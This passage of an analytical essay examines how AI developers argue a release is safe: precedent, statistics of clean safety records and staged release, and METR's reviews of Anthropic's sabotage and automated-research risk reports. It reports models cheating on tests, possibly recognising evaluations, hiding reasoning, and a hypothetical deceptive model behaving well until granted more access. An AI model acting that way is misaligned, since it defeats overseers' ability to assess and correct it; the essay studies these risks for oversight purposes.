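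One objection is that this leads to "reference-class tennis", in which each side keeps proposing a class that suits it, and people end up relying on intuition anyway. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that readers can at least see which class a high or low estimate depends on. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, has complained that people use such comparisons to shut down discussion. Freitas-Groff agrees that they should only be a starting point.

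Both replies seem right, but they support only a modest use of the method. A range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6 can show that a risk deserves attention, but it can't show that a developer has met a risk threshold near either end. A developer that reports a figure from one class should also give the figures from the other plausible classes.

### "AI is different"

Critics think people can protect almost any belief from evidence by saying that AI is different, a common reason for dismissing these comparisons. They can reply that superhuman AI lies outside the sample of past inventions that turned out to be manageable, or that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around factories or laws that would otherwise slow it down. Because the future system is so loosely specified, anyone can give it whatever property their argument needs. Critics also point out that scholars still disagree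 about the causes of past events despite having full archives, so predictions about an unprecedented system deserve even less confidence.

Defenders of reasoning from concepts reply that past cases can't settle some questions about AI. Electricity and television did not automate all mental work, but they never had a clear way to do so, and AI does. On questions such as whether people could lose control of powerful AI, they see no good alternative to conceptual reasoning, although they accept that it is error-prone.

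The defenders are right about electricity. They name a specific difference and show why it matters to the result, as Bartha's test requires. "Enough intelligence overcomes any obstacle" fails that test because it leaves out which obstacle and how intelligence would overcome it. It is also hard to think of an observation that would count against the claim. Anyone who claims a difference should at least state what evidence would prove the claim wrong.

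Rejecting a comparison also doesn't establish the opposite conclusion. Someone who dismisses past inventions as evidence of safety can't cite humanity's effect on other species as evidence of danger without explaining why that comparison holds when the others don't. In a release decision, though, a failed comparison mainly weakens the developer's case, because the developer has to show that the system is safe. If Oak really is different from everything before it, Larch can't rely on precedents and needs direct evidence about Oak.

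### Experiments on deciding by precedent

*Case Law Grounding* (Chen and Zhang 2025, first circulated in 2023) tested whether people and AI models decide better from past cases than from written rules. Thirty-five members of three Reddit communities decided whether moderators should remove comments, and 60 other people from two demographic groups rated how toxic posts were. Participants saw either the rules or 15 similar past cases. Those who saw the cases then marked which ones applied, and the outcomes of the marked cases determined the decision.

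People and AI models matched the groups' recorded decisions more often when they decided from cases than when they decided from rules. The improvement was statistically significant in four of the five groups, at 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points for people and 20.8 to 32.9 points for AI models. In the fifth, the Reddit community AmItheAsshole, the gains of 3.3 points for people and 10.6 points for AI models could have been due to chance.

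The precedents apparently had to be binding to help. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, people who saw the same cases but made their own final decision did not do significantly better than people with rules. AmItheAsshole was again the exception: non-binding cases produced a significant gain of 20 points there.

Chen and Zhang measured how consistent decisions were with a group's past judgements, but did not directly test whether two people given the same case would agree. They also treated the past judgements as correct, which makes sense when the question is what a community finds acceptable. A reviewer of an AI release can't make that assumption, because the earlier release may have been a mistake.

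Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, tested how wrong decisions recorded in past cases affect AI models' decisions. They gave the models written policies, a borderline refund or claim request, and three past cases nearly identical to it, then changed only the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve". Across 65 requests under nine policies paraphrased from real ones, this raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by about 42 points. With invented policies, the rate rose by 54 points for DeepSeek and about 31 for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. DeepSeek approved one request in none of six attempts before the change and in all six after it.

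The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When Yao and colleagues removed the recorded decisions, DeepSeek approved requests 26 points less often beside cases that deserved approval than beside cases that deserved denial. A request may look weaker next to strong ones. The effect was about the same size whether human judges thought the request deserved approval or denial, so the model wasn't just correcting errors. A developer that uses an AI model to help with release decisions should therefore check whether swapping the precedents or hiding their outcomes changes the model's answer.

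Precedent may influence human judges less than their written reasons suggest. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, Spamann and Klöhn (2016) gave US federal judges an appeal to decide and varied a weak precedent and legally irrelevant details about the defendant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the decisions, but the rate at which judges upheld the lower court's ruling differed by 45% between the two defendants. The judges' written reasons discussed the precedent but never mentioned the defendant's characteristics. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) ran a similar experiment with 299 judges from seven countries and barely detected any effect of precedent.

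These experiments used particular precedents in invented appeals, so they don't show that judges generally ignore earlier rulings. But they are a reason not to assume that a precedent cited in a written justification led to the decision. A reviewer could ask for notes from the developer's internal discussions to see whether anyone mentioned the precedent before the company decided.

### Consistent and wrong

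A set of decisions is consistent, in Horty's sense, if none of them breaks the a fortiori rule. *A Modal Logic for Temporal and Jurisdictional Classifier Models* (2025) gives an example of an inconsistent set that requires opposite outcomes in the same new case. Larch's decisions would be inconsistent in this way if it refused Cedar but then released a model that scored 65, had safeguards that lasted three days and worked unsupervised for ten hours. A public model that scored 62, had safeguards that lasted four days and worked unsupervised for nine hours would be worse than Cedar but better than the model Larch had released, so Larch would have to both refuse and release it.

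A reviewer who finds such a contradiction can conclude that at least one decision was wrong or that the list of factors is incomplete. Finding none is much less informative. If Larch should never have released Alder, releasing Maple may well repeat the mistake, even though the two decisions are consistent.

Repeated decisions can also look like independent evidence when they aren't. Suppose a model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each reviewer who examines it independently is right 70% of the time. If ten such reviewers all conclude it is safe, the chance that they are wrong is about 0.02%. But if the first two conclude it is safe and the other eight simply follow them, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 16%.

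An information cascade occurs when people follow earlier decisions instead of relying on their own information. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021) discusses the concern that judges who respect precedent fail to pass on what they learned from their own cases. It also reports the legal scholar Eric Talley's argument that cascades should be rare in courts, partly because judges publish reasons that later judges can examine. AI companies often black out parts of their reasoning, so outside reviewers have less of this protection. Reviewers can restore some of that protection by writing down their own verdict on a new model before they read the decisions about earlier ones.

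## What a short safety record can prove

Developers can cite their whole record as well as individual precedents. If a company has released ten models without a catastrophe, a reviewer has to decide how much this shows about the eleventh.

### The bound from a clean record

Suppose that every release has the same chance, p, of causing a catastrophe, and that the releases are independent. The chance that n releases all pass without a catastrophe is then (1 − p)^n. If p were large, a long clean record would take a lot of luck. Statisticians commonly set an upper limit at the value of p for which that luck would have had a probability of only 5%. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives:

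95% upper limit on p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n

For ten releases, the limit is about 26%, so at this level of confidence the record rules out only a catastrophe rate above about one in four releases, which hardly anyone believed. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1% as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over a deployment. Showing from the record alone that the chance is that low would take about 3,000 clean releases. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000, or 2,500 years at one release a month.

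The 26% is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate of it. If the true chance were one in a million, the record would look the same. A developer could lower the limit to about 3% by counting a hundred clean releases from the whole industry, but it would have to assume that a careless company's releases are no riskier than its own.

### What the reviewer believed beforehand

A reviewer needs a starting belief about p to estimate from a clean record the probability that the next release goes wrong. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Under that assumption, the chance of another success after n successes in n trials is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2), so after ten clean releases the chance of a catastrophe at the eleventh is 1 in 12. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) applied this rule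 to companies that trust a new product because their development method has always worked. A developer that cites ten safe releases under the same safety policy makes a similar argument.

Other starting beliefs give very different answers:

| Starting belief | Chance of catastrophe before the ten releases | Chance at the eleventh |
|---|---|---|
| Every value of p is equally likely | 1 in 2 | 1 in 12 |
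| Catastrophe is impossible with 50% probability; otherwise every value is equally likely | 1 in 4 | 1 in 144 |
| The same as Laplace's, but after 998 earlier clean releases | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,010 |

In the bottom row, the ten releases barely changed the estimate. A developer that reports a chance of 1 in 1,010 "based on our record" is reporting its starting belief, so a reviewer should always ask for the estimate before the record was taken into account as well as the one after.

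Littlewood and Strigini give an example from software testing. A program runs for 1,000 hours without failing, and an observer concludes that it has a 50% chance of running for another million hours. To reach that conclusion in one version of the example, the observer must have put that chance at about 46% before the test began.

### The worst case that fits a few beliefs

A reviewer can often defend one or two beliefs about a system but not a complete set of starting probabilities. In that case, the reviewer can use conservative Bayesian inference, which means stating only the beliefs that the evidence supports, considering every complete set of starting probabilities consistent with them, and reporting the worst result that any of these gives. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) presents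 an early version of the method.

Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2024), in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, describe the simplest case. Engineers are 99% sure that a system fails at most once in a billion uses, and certain that it fails at most once in a thousand. The worst-case chance of failure at the next use is:

0.99 × 1/1,000,000,000 + 0.01 × 1/1,000 ≈ 1 in 100,000

Almost all of this comes from the 1% doubt, so the answer would barely change if the engineers improved their main claim to one in a trillion.

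Now suppose a developer is 90% sure that the chance of catastrophe per release is at most 1 in 10,000, but can't defend any estimate of the risk in the other 10%. Before the first release, the worst-case chance of catastrophe is about 1 in 10, because catastrophe could be certain in that other 10%. Ten clean releases rule that out. The worst remaining possibility is a chance of about 9% per release, which is dangerous but would still produce ten clean releases 37% of the time. In that case, the 10% probability falls to about 4%, and the worst-case chance at the eleventh release is about 4% of 9%, or 1 in 260. This is far below 1 in 10, but still nearly 40 times the limit the developer claimed.

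Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, stress that with this method the worst case depends on the claim being assessed. The starting beliefs that are worst for a claim about the next release may not be worst for one about the next hundred. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing them for a different claim always makes the result too optimistic.

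The developer also has to justify the 90%. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) suggests studying how often safety claims in an industry have turned out to be wrong, and how badly. It gives the example of the early Space Shuttle software, which was carefully developed but had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly.

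### The 1993 argument about testing

Littlewood and Strigini wrote about systems such as flight controls, for which aviation rules allowed less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculated that if an observer has no strong starting beliefs and sees a system run for some period without failing, they should give it a 50% chance of running that long again without failing. To have a 50% chance of running a billion more hours without failing, the system would already need to have run for a billion hours without failing.

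In the same year, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli reached a similar conclusion from classical statistics in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running one copy would wait 1.14 million years, on average, for the first failure. With 10,000 copies, they would still wait 114 years. Fixing bugs as they appear doesn't solve the problem, because the remaining bugs are rarer and take longer to find.

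Engineers also can't easily show that a system has a tiny failure rate by multiplying the failure rates of several layers of protection. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 separately written versions of the same program, each run on a million inputs. The versions failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. An AI developer that multiplies the failure rate of its filter by that of its account monitoring assumes that the two fail independently. Butler and Finelli add that experiments can disprove independence but can't confirm it at very low failure rates, because joint failures would be too rare to observe.

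One reply is that engineers have evidence about a system beyond its test results. Littlewood and Strigini agreed, but found that adding a good development record to a long failure-free test raised confidence only modestly. Another reply is that testing has become much cheaper. Their 2011 retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accepted this but noted that it leaves doubt about whether the simulated tests are set up and marked correctly. Butler and Finelli themselves allowed an exception for slow systems. If a system receives one input a month and testers can check each input in a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 16 days.

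A more promising reply is that a system might have no dangerous fault. If engineers are 90% sure of this, the chance of a failure caused by such a fault can't exceed 10%, however long the system runs. This argument works best for simple systems. Nobody could plausibly claim this about everything a large language model does, but a developer might claim it about one ability, as in an inability argument.

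Some practitioners reject failure probabilities for design faults, and Western aviation regulators ask for evidence of good engineering practice instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that anyone who prefers one set of practices to another is still claiming that it leads to fewer accidents. They also say that the limit on what testing can show depends on the system and the evidence, so they have not set a universal one. Designers can also require less reliability from the software. Under British nuclear guidance at the time, a plant's designers could never assume that safety software failed less often than once in 10,000 demands, so they needed separate protection as well.

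### Why model releases don't fit the formula

The calculation for ten releases assumed that p stays the same, but each new model is usually more capable than the last. Suppose the chance of catastrophe doubles with every release and reaches 1% at the tenth. All ten releases would still have about a 98% chance of passing safely, but the chance of catastrophe at the thirteenth would be 8%. Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* that fine-tuning and new releases keep changing how a model makes decisions, so standard calculations of the time between failures are insufficient. They recommend estimating risk in broad bands, such as factors of ten.

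An older version's safety record can still support the case for a new version. The industrial safety standard IEC 61508 allows this only when the system and its use are identical. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) calls this arguably too strict and shows that the old record can reduce the testing a new version needs if there is good evidence that the new version is no worse. But in the paper's worst-case calculations, a very long clean record for the old version eventually increases the testing needed for the new one. This is because the stated beliefs don't rule out that the new version is bad precisely when the old one is extremely good, and a long clean record makes it more likely that it is. An AI developer would first have to show that a more capable model is no more dangerous, and the added capability is usually the reason to doubt this.

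The way customers use a model also changes, even when the model doesn't. A safety record from customers who ask for help with essays provides little evidence about the same model's safety when customers let it run a company's servers.

Harm may also take time to appear. Suppose a developer made its ten releases over two and a half years, and a group would need two years to turn a model's help into an attack. If only two of the releases are more than two years old, the record covers only two trials, and the upper limit rises from 26% to 78%. Unreported harm also raises the limit. If the developer would learn of only half the cases of serious misuse, the limit after ten releases with no reported cases is 52%.

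The worst catastrophes also bias the safety record. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) observes that when a failure would destroy the robot, the data engineers collect never includes that failure. Similarly, if a catastrophe would put its developer out of business, every developer still releasing models has no such catastrophe on its record, whether it was careful or lucky.

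### Counting conversations instead of releases

A developer may object that ten releases include billions of conversations. After a billion conversations without a catastrophe, the formula gives an upper limit of 3 in a billion per conversation, which looks much better than 26% per release.

But if customers have another billion conversations next year, that limit allows an average of three catastrophes. Counting conversations doesn't strengthen a developer's claim about next year, because splitting the same year into smaller pieces lowers the limit for each piece and raises the number of pieces by the same factor.

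Counting conversations is legitimate when the claim is about conversations and they are close to independent trials. For example, a developer might want to know how often its filter lets through an ordinary dangerous request. If it samples 30,000 such requests at random, has people check each one, and finds no failures, it can claim a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. The claim holds only if the model, filter and mix of requests stay the same and the checkers can recognise a failure.

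Conversations are often not independent. Suppose 1,000 attackers make 1,000 attempts each, and none gets through. If each attacker's attempts would either all succeed or all fail, depending on the attacker's skill, the developer has 1,000 independent trials rather than a million. The upper limit on the success rate is then 0.3% per attacker, instead of 3 in a million per attempt. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can significantly change worst-case results.

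Every copy of a model also shares the same weights. If a model would sabotage its developer only after gaining access to a certain system, a billion conversations without that access don't test for that danger.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can limit the harm while it gathers evidence by starting with a few users and adding more as the record grows. Bishop and colleagues worked out how quickly a deployment can expand, using self-driving vehicles as their example. They start with the probability that a system has no fault that could cause an accident, assume the worst case for everything else, and calculate how much further operation a clean record supports, an amount they call the confidence horizon.

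| Further operation, compared with the past | Starting belief needed for 95% confidence of no accident | Starting belief needed for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| One-fifth as much | 50% | 86% |
| The same amount | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times as much | 92% | 98% |
| 100 times as much | 95% | 99% |

Suppose Larch is 92% sure that its new model can't cause a certain kind of serious incident. It gives the model to 1,000 customers for a month, and no such incident occurs. Larch can now be 95% confident that the next 5,000 customer-months will also be free of these incidents. If it opens the model to 100,000 customers, they will reach that total in a day and a half. If it opens the model to 2,500 customers, they will take two months. If no incident occurs in those two months, Larch can have the same confidence in another two months with 15,000 customers.

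A clean record covers less calendar time when use is growing. At a constant level of use, a clean year at this level of belief covers the next five years. If the developer adds users at a steady rate from zero, it covers about 17 months. If total use doubles every six months, a clean record of any length covers about 15 months. Many models won't stay in service long enough for these limits to matter, and a successor starts its own record.

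The table also shows the method's main weakness, which is that at 99% confidence the starting belief has to be almost as strong as the conclusion. This matters for severe harms, because a 5% chance of an incident at each stage might be tolerable for a temporary outage but not for mass deaths. Early users may also be unrepresentative. The organisations that received Claude Mythos Preview to fix their own software had little reason to attack anyone, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what criminals would do with it. METR gave some weight to public use when it reviewed Claude Opus 4.6, and public users at least include people with worse motives.

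### Near misses and expiry dates

Near misses can provide evidence much faster than disasters because they happen more often. Suppose Larch's staff find 20 cases in 10,000 customer-months in which someone got past the filter but gave up before doing harm. If one such case in a hundred would normally lead to harm, the estimated rate of harm is 1 in 50,000 customer-months. The absence of harm alone would give only an upper limit of 3 in 10,000. But Larch has to justify the one-in-a-hundred figure, and Bishop and colleagues describe the link between such indicators and actual safety as the major concern for self-driving vehicles.

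The quality of the records matters as much as the number of cases. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) studies a safety monitor that either allows a vehicle's planned action or intervenes. Assessors could reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they tried to be cautious, if the logs recorded the monitor's mistakes without distinguishing missed dangers from false alarms. An AI developer should therefore record the dangerous requests its filter allowed separately from the harmless ones it blocked.

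Developers also have to set up these records before they need them. The European Commission's code of practice warns that information about what led to a serious incident is often scattered, and may be lost or overwritten by the time the developer learns of the incident.

An expiry date limits how long a developer can rely on an old judgement. A limit based on amount of use makes more sense than one based on months, because a popular model accumulates exposure faster. Larch could let its approval lapse after 5,000 customer-months, or earlier if it changes the model, the filter or the tools the model can use. The European code similarly requires developers to run lighter tests at trigger points, which they may define by time, computing power, or who has access to the model.

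Expiry produces evidence only if someone then compares the record with a prediction. If Larch predicted at most two near misses per thousand customer-months and finds twelve, it misunderstood how people attack the model, even if nobody was hurt. Without a prediction, it could easily describe the same twelve near misses as proof that the safeguards work.

### Harms with no second chance

Staged release limits harm when the damage grows with the number of users. But a single user could start an outbreak of a pathogen that spreads from person to person, and that user could be among the first thousand. A model that copies itself onto outside computers can escape during internal testing, before the first stage begins. A developer that has published a model's weights can't return to an earlier stage after a bad result.

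A model that deliberately hides its aims is even harder to judge by its safety record. It might behave well while its access is limited and misbehave only after its clean record leads the developer to give it more. The record would then be longest just before the failure, and the developer might have no near misses to learn from.

For these harms, a developer needs direct evidence before release that the model lacks the necessary ability or that some barrier would stop it. Strigini (2025), in slides for a workshop, also recommends "backup claims" that would still hold if the main claim were wrong. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that the chance of an accident is at most 1 in 10 million but, if they are wrong, can show only that it is at most 1 in 100. The overall chance could then be as high as about 1 in 1,000. If they can show that the chance is at most 1 in 10,000 even when the main claim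 fails, that upper limit falls to about 1 in 100,000. For a biological weapon, the backup claim might be that DNA suppliers would refuse the order. This helps only if the suppliers' screening would still work when the model's safeguards had failed, which the developer can't assume if the model can design DNA that gets past screening.

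## What METR found when it reviewed Anthropic's risk reports

METR published three reviews of Anthropic's risk arguments between October 2025 and May 2026. It agreed with Anthropic's overall conclusion each time, but became less satisfied with the arguments. In two of the reviews, METR relied on months of public use without a disaster, which is evidence no developer has on release day.

### How METR scores an argument

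METR gives each main claim in a risk report up to three scores. The first, adequacy of information, depends on whether the developer explained its evidence clearly and supplied everything it easily could. The second, analytical rigor, depends on whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer's confidence matches the evidence. The third reflects whether METR agrees with the claim, based on the report and anything else it knows.

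METR also lists its specific objections and grades them:

- A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion.
- A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR doesn't think it affects the key conclusion.
- A critical issue is severe enough that it probably does affect the key conclusion.

METR can therefore accept a claim and still mark down the argument for it. The grades have a weakness, because they depend on what else METR knows. If Anthropic's only evidence for a claim is poor but METR's own tests support the claim, METR grades the poor evidence as a significant issue rather than a critical one. METR found no critical issues in any of the three reviews, but it acknowledged in May that, without outside evidence, it would have graded some issues critical. A reader who looks only for critical issues will overestimate the strength of Anthropic's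 arguments.

### From the pilot to Opus 4.6

METR first reviewed a pilot report on sabotage that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote at Anthropic as practice for possible future requirements under the company's policy. Sabotage here means harmful actions that a model takes on its own and that contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4 was unreliable at tasks longer than tens of minutes, couldn't reliably hide its reasoning on complex tasks, and was unlikely to have stable dangerous goals.

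METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) agreed with the claim about reliability and mostly agreed with the other two. METR's main concern was that the model might behave well because it recognised tests, without ever writing down that it had. METR still agreed that the risk was very low, partly because of its experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4's abilities were so limited.

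The review also uncovered a mistake. METR had asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, including that it had not trained the model's written reasoning to look harmless. Anthropic first answered that such training pressure had been negligible. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised the report. Readers of the public version could not have discovered the mistake. METR also wanted to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, but it had done only one interview by the time it published.

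METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), published in March, examined the same kind of argument about the much more capable Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic again concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible, and METR again agreed.

| | October 2025: Opus 4 and 4.1 | March 2026: Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| METR's view of the overall conclusion | Agrees | Agrees, but would be less confident without weeks of public use |
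| Anthropic's claim that the model can't hide bad aims or reasoning | Mostly agrees, for complex tasks | Uncertain |
| Evidence that limits what the model can do | Sufficient | Very limited |
| Main requests for evidence | Record incidents, develop tests for much longer tasks, predict performance in advance | Replace a staff survey with stricter tests, study whether the model recognises tests |
| Main requests for reducing risk | Avoid unnecessary training pressure on the model's reasoning, remove discussions of scheming from training data | Monitor far more internal coding sessions, use several different models for important checks |

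In October METR recommended that Anthropic find ways to set an upper limit on what models can do in tasks that take tens or hundreds of hours. By February Anthropic was relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees to set that limit. METR replied in March that testing models on such long tasks was still feasible. It also complained that Anthropic had made few falsifiable predictions about long tasks, although METR had asked for more predictions in the pilot.

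METR also reviewed Anthropic's argument from precedent, which was that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to have dangerous goals because it closely resembled Opus 4.5 in training and capabilities. Based on its own tests and confidential information about the training, METR judged that the two models might be too different for Opus 4.5's behaviour to give strong reassurance. It had caught Opus 4.6 cheating in 19 test runs, compared with five for Opus 4.5, although it hadn't tested them in quite the same way. A reviewer without the training details could only have noted that Anthropic considered the models similar.

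METR also objected that Anthropic had dropped a condition from the pilot, and wanted it restored. In the pilot, Anthropic's conclusion applied to later models only if no other major AI developer used Claude at scale, since another company might have weaker safeguards. Without this condition, Anthropic could keep applying the conclusion after Claude had gained better opportunities for sabotage elsewhere.

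### The survey of sixteen employees

The third review covered one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. Anthropic worries that AI models could automate research and development (R&D), which might speed up technological progress so much that the balance of power shifts suddenly or people lose control. The company argued that Opus 4.6 was not close to fully automating AI research, and that this was enough to consider the risk low for now.

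Most of Anthropic's tests could no longer support that argument. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 scored at or near the maximum on most tasks in one internal set of research problems. In another set, a score below 0.6 would have ruled out that the model was equivalent to an entry-level researcher, but Opus 4.6 scored 0.613. The company also estimated, with low confidence, that AI progress had been fairly steady. It therefore based its conclusion mainly on the survey.

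Anthropic asked 16 technical staff whether it could turn Opus 4.6 into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months by improving the tools and software around the model. Eleven chose the lowest answer available, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three said a replacement was likely, and two said it was already possible.

Anthropic then contacted those five people. It said they had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. In the risk report, it wrote that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. But Anthropic told METR in correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. The correct result after the follow-up was 15 answers of "under 50%" and one missing answer. METR had repeated the mistake in March, despite its confidential access, when it wrote that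 all five had changed their answers.

### What the survey can show

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) treats the breadth of the survey's lowest answer as a significant issue. The 16 employees would have ticked the same box whether they all thought the chance that Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher was 40% or 0.1%. Surveying a thousand people wouldn't fix this, because Anthropic still wouldn't know which of the two they meant. METR was therefore right to treat the small sample as only a minor issue.

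METR was concerned that employees might feel pressure to give a more reassuring answer in the follow-up conversations than in the survey. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations. The follow-up could bias the result even without pressure. Suppose two people answered "likely" because they had too easy a threshold in mind, and two answered "unlikely" because they had too hard a one in mind. If Anthropic questions only the people who said "likely", it will correct their mistake but won't discover the other one.

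The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. The survey began by explaining that Anthropic would use it to help rule a higher risk level in or out. The most important question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" in the next three months. METR considered the wording a minor issue.

METR was more worried that employees can't judge such things accurately, however neutral the question. Its randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity had left it sceptical of people's estimates of how AI affects their own work. It especially doubted that people could judge how much a model they had barely used might do with better tools. Some of the employees' experience was also with earlier versions of Opus 4.6.

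METR recommended that Anthropic survey more people, use neutral wording, offer an answer such as "under 1%" or let people give any percentage, and report how long each person had used the model. It also suggested that Anthropic track measures that might give earlier warning, such as how efficiently its algorithms use computing power and how much it spends on research.

A survey like this is still worth running, because Anthropic's researchers probably know more than anyone about where the model fails at their work. They said, for example, that Opus 4.6 couldn't manage ambiguous week-long tasks by itself and didn't know enough about the organisation to set priorities. These observations seem more useful than the count of answers, because someone can turn them into tests.

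Anthropic kept using staff surveys after it developed Claude Mythos Preview. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* criticizes the later survey for mostly capturing impressions and having no clear connection to any particular measure of how much AI speeds up research. METR's proposed changes wouldn't fully solve that problem, because an employee's answer can be a precise percentage and still be a guess.

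### Gaps in the reasoning

Even a perfect survey would have left two significant issues. One is that AI could greatly speed up research before it can replace the whole research team. METR gives the example of models that write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people choose the overall direction.

Anthropic had accepted this elsewhere in the same report. Its recommendations for the industry cover models that can fully automate "or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of large research teams. Anthropic concluded that its models didn't meet that description, but almost all of its evidence was about full automation. Its main evidence about acceleration was the low-confidence estimate that progress was steady.

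The other gap concerns fields outside AI. Anthropic used AI research as an early proxy for automation in every field, assuming that models would become dangerous in AI research first. METR thought this was probably right but wanted an argument for it, such as a comparison of how models and human experts perform in different fields. The assumption could fail if, for example, a model automated some part of weapons research while still struggling to replace an AI researcher.

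In its scores, METR agreed that Opus 4.6 couldn't fully automate research and that the risk of catastrophe was very low. But it was uncertain whether the inability to fully automate research was enough to make the risk low, so it needed other reasons to accept that the risk was very low.

### Where the missing evidence came from

METR got those reasons mainly from outside the risk report. It had tested Opus 4.6 itself, and by the time it finished the review, people had been using the model for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field. Anthropic also privately supplied examples of the model's mistakes, results on a general capability index, and details of how employees used the model. METR found this information meaningful but still needed the evidence from outside the company to conclude that the risk was very low.

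METR could have completed its tests before Anthropic released the model if Anthropic had given it access early enough. Anthropic had published the model's system card by 6 February. Two months later, METR did test a version of Mythos Preview before release. On an unpublished machine-learning problem, that version rediscovered four of five key insights, compared with two of five for Opus 4.6, according to an online profile titled *METR*. In its June progress report, METR (2026) also lists a pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

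The record of public use could not have existed on release day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a reviewer that day sees a 10% chance that a model can automate a dangerous field. If it can, there is an 80% chance that someone will credibly report this within three months. Three months without a report would then lower the reviewer's estimate to about 2%. If the chance of a report in the first two weeks is only 10%, two weeks without one would lower the estimate only to about 9%.

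The 80% may also be too high, because a company that had automated its own research would have good commercial reasons to keep that secret, and a hostile government would have stronger reasons to do so.

The risk report's evidence alone would probably not have persuaded METR. METR doesn't say what it would have concluded from that evidence plus its own tests, so a reader can't tell whether a full review on release day would have supported the conclusion. A future review could easily make this clear by giving separate verdicts on the evidence available at release and on everything learned since.

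This matters because a developer can't wait for months of public use before deciding whether to allow public use. It could instead collect evidence from months of internal use, which might be better evidence about automated research because the company's own researchers are most likely to notice it. But the reviewer would need access to the internal records, and the model could already be dangerous during those months.

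The evidence about Opus 4.6 was also of little use for the next decision. Anthropic had announced the much stronger Mythos Preview before METR finished its review, and METR said its conclusions did not apply to that model.

### Dates, documents and a veto

METR began the pilot review on 20 August 2025 and finished it on 28 October. It officially started reviewing the Opus 4.6 sabotage report on 11 February 2026, the day after Anthropic published it, and sent Anthropic its final drafts on 4 March.

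Anthropic gave METR a confidential supplement on 6 March for the review of automated research. It contained an internal review of the risk report, some results from monitoring the pace of AI progress, the survey questions, and details of the follow-up. METR also used material from the sabotage review, including passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version. METR sent Anthropic a list of disagreements on 25 March, a draft on 14 April, and two finished versions on 27 April. It published them on 8 May.

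The original version assesses the risk report as it stood on 27 April. The updated version takes account of two corrections METR expected Anthropic to make. Anthropic would state that one employee had never directly answered the question, and would specify that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the software around the model. METR therefore dropped one significant issue and one minor one, leaving four significant and three minor. The remaining issues concerned the survey itself and the reasoning, so better wording couldn't resolve them.

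METR's documents don't confirm that Anthropic made the corrections. One copy of the February report on Anthropic's servers has the original claim about the 16 participants, so anyone who cites the survey should check which version they have. Anthropic doesn't appear to have published a separate reply to the May review. For the pilot, however, Anthropic (2025) said it had edited its report in response to the reviews.

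In its post about the May review, METR (2026) recommends that readers use the original version. This is good advice, because a company's argument often improves a lot during a review. METR's draft review of the pilot listed six significant issues and 17 minor ones, while the published version listed only three and nine. Between the two versions of the March review, METR removed two significant issues and six minor ones. Fixing mistakes is one of the main benefits of a review, but a reader who sees only the final version can't tell how well the company reasons without help.

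For both 2026 reviews, Anthropic could also veto publication. METR says this was because the two organisations were still trying out the process, and that it wants to limit Anthropic's control to removing sensitive information. Anthropic removed nothing from the May review. In March, METR reworded its description of one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the model.

The veto makes three agreements in a row harder to interpret, because the published verdicts might be more favourable than the full set. There is no evidence that Anthropic blocked a verdict, and it allowed METR to disclose throughout that the reviews were under way. People could therefore ask about any review that METR announced but never published. But a reviewer may soften its criticism to avoid a veto, and outsiders would not see that. METR wrote that it had not changed the pilot review's conclusions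 or tone in response to Anthropic's check before publication, but it made no similar statement about the two reviews that Anthropic could veto.

### When the reviewer writes the assessment

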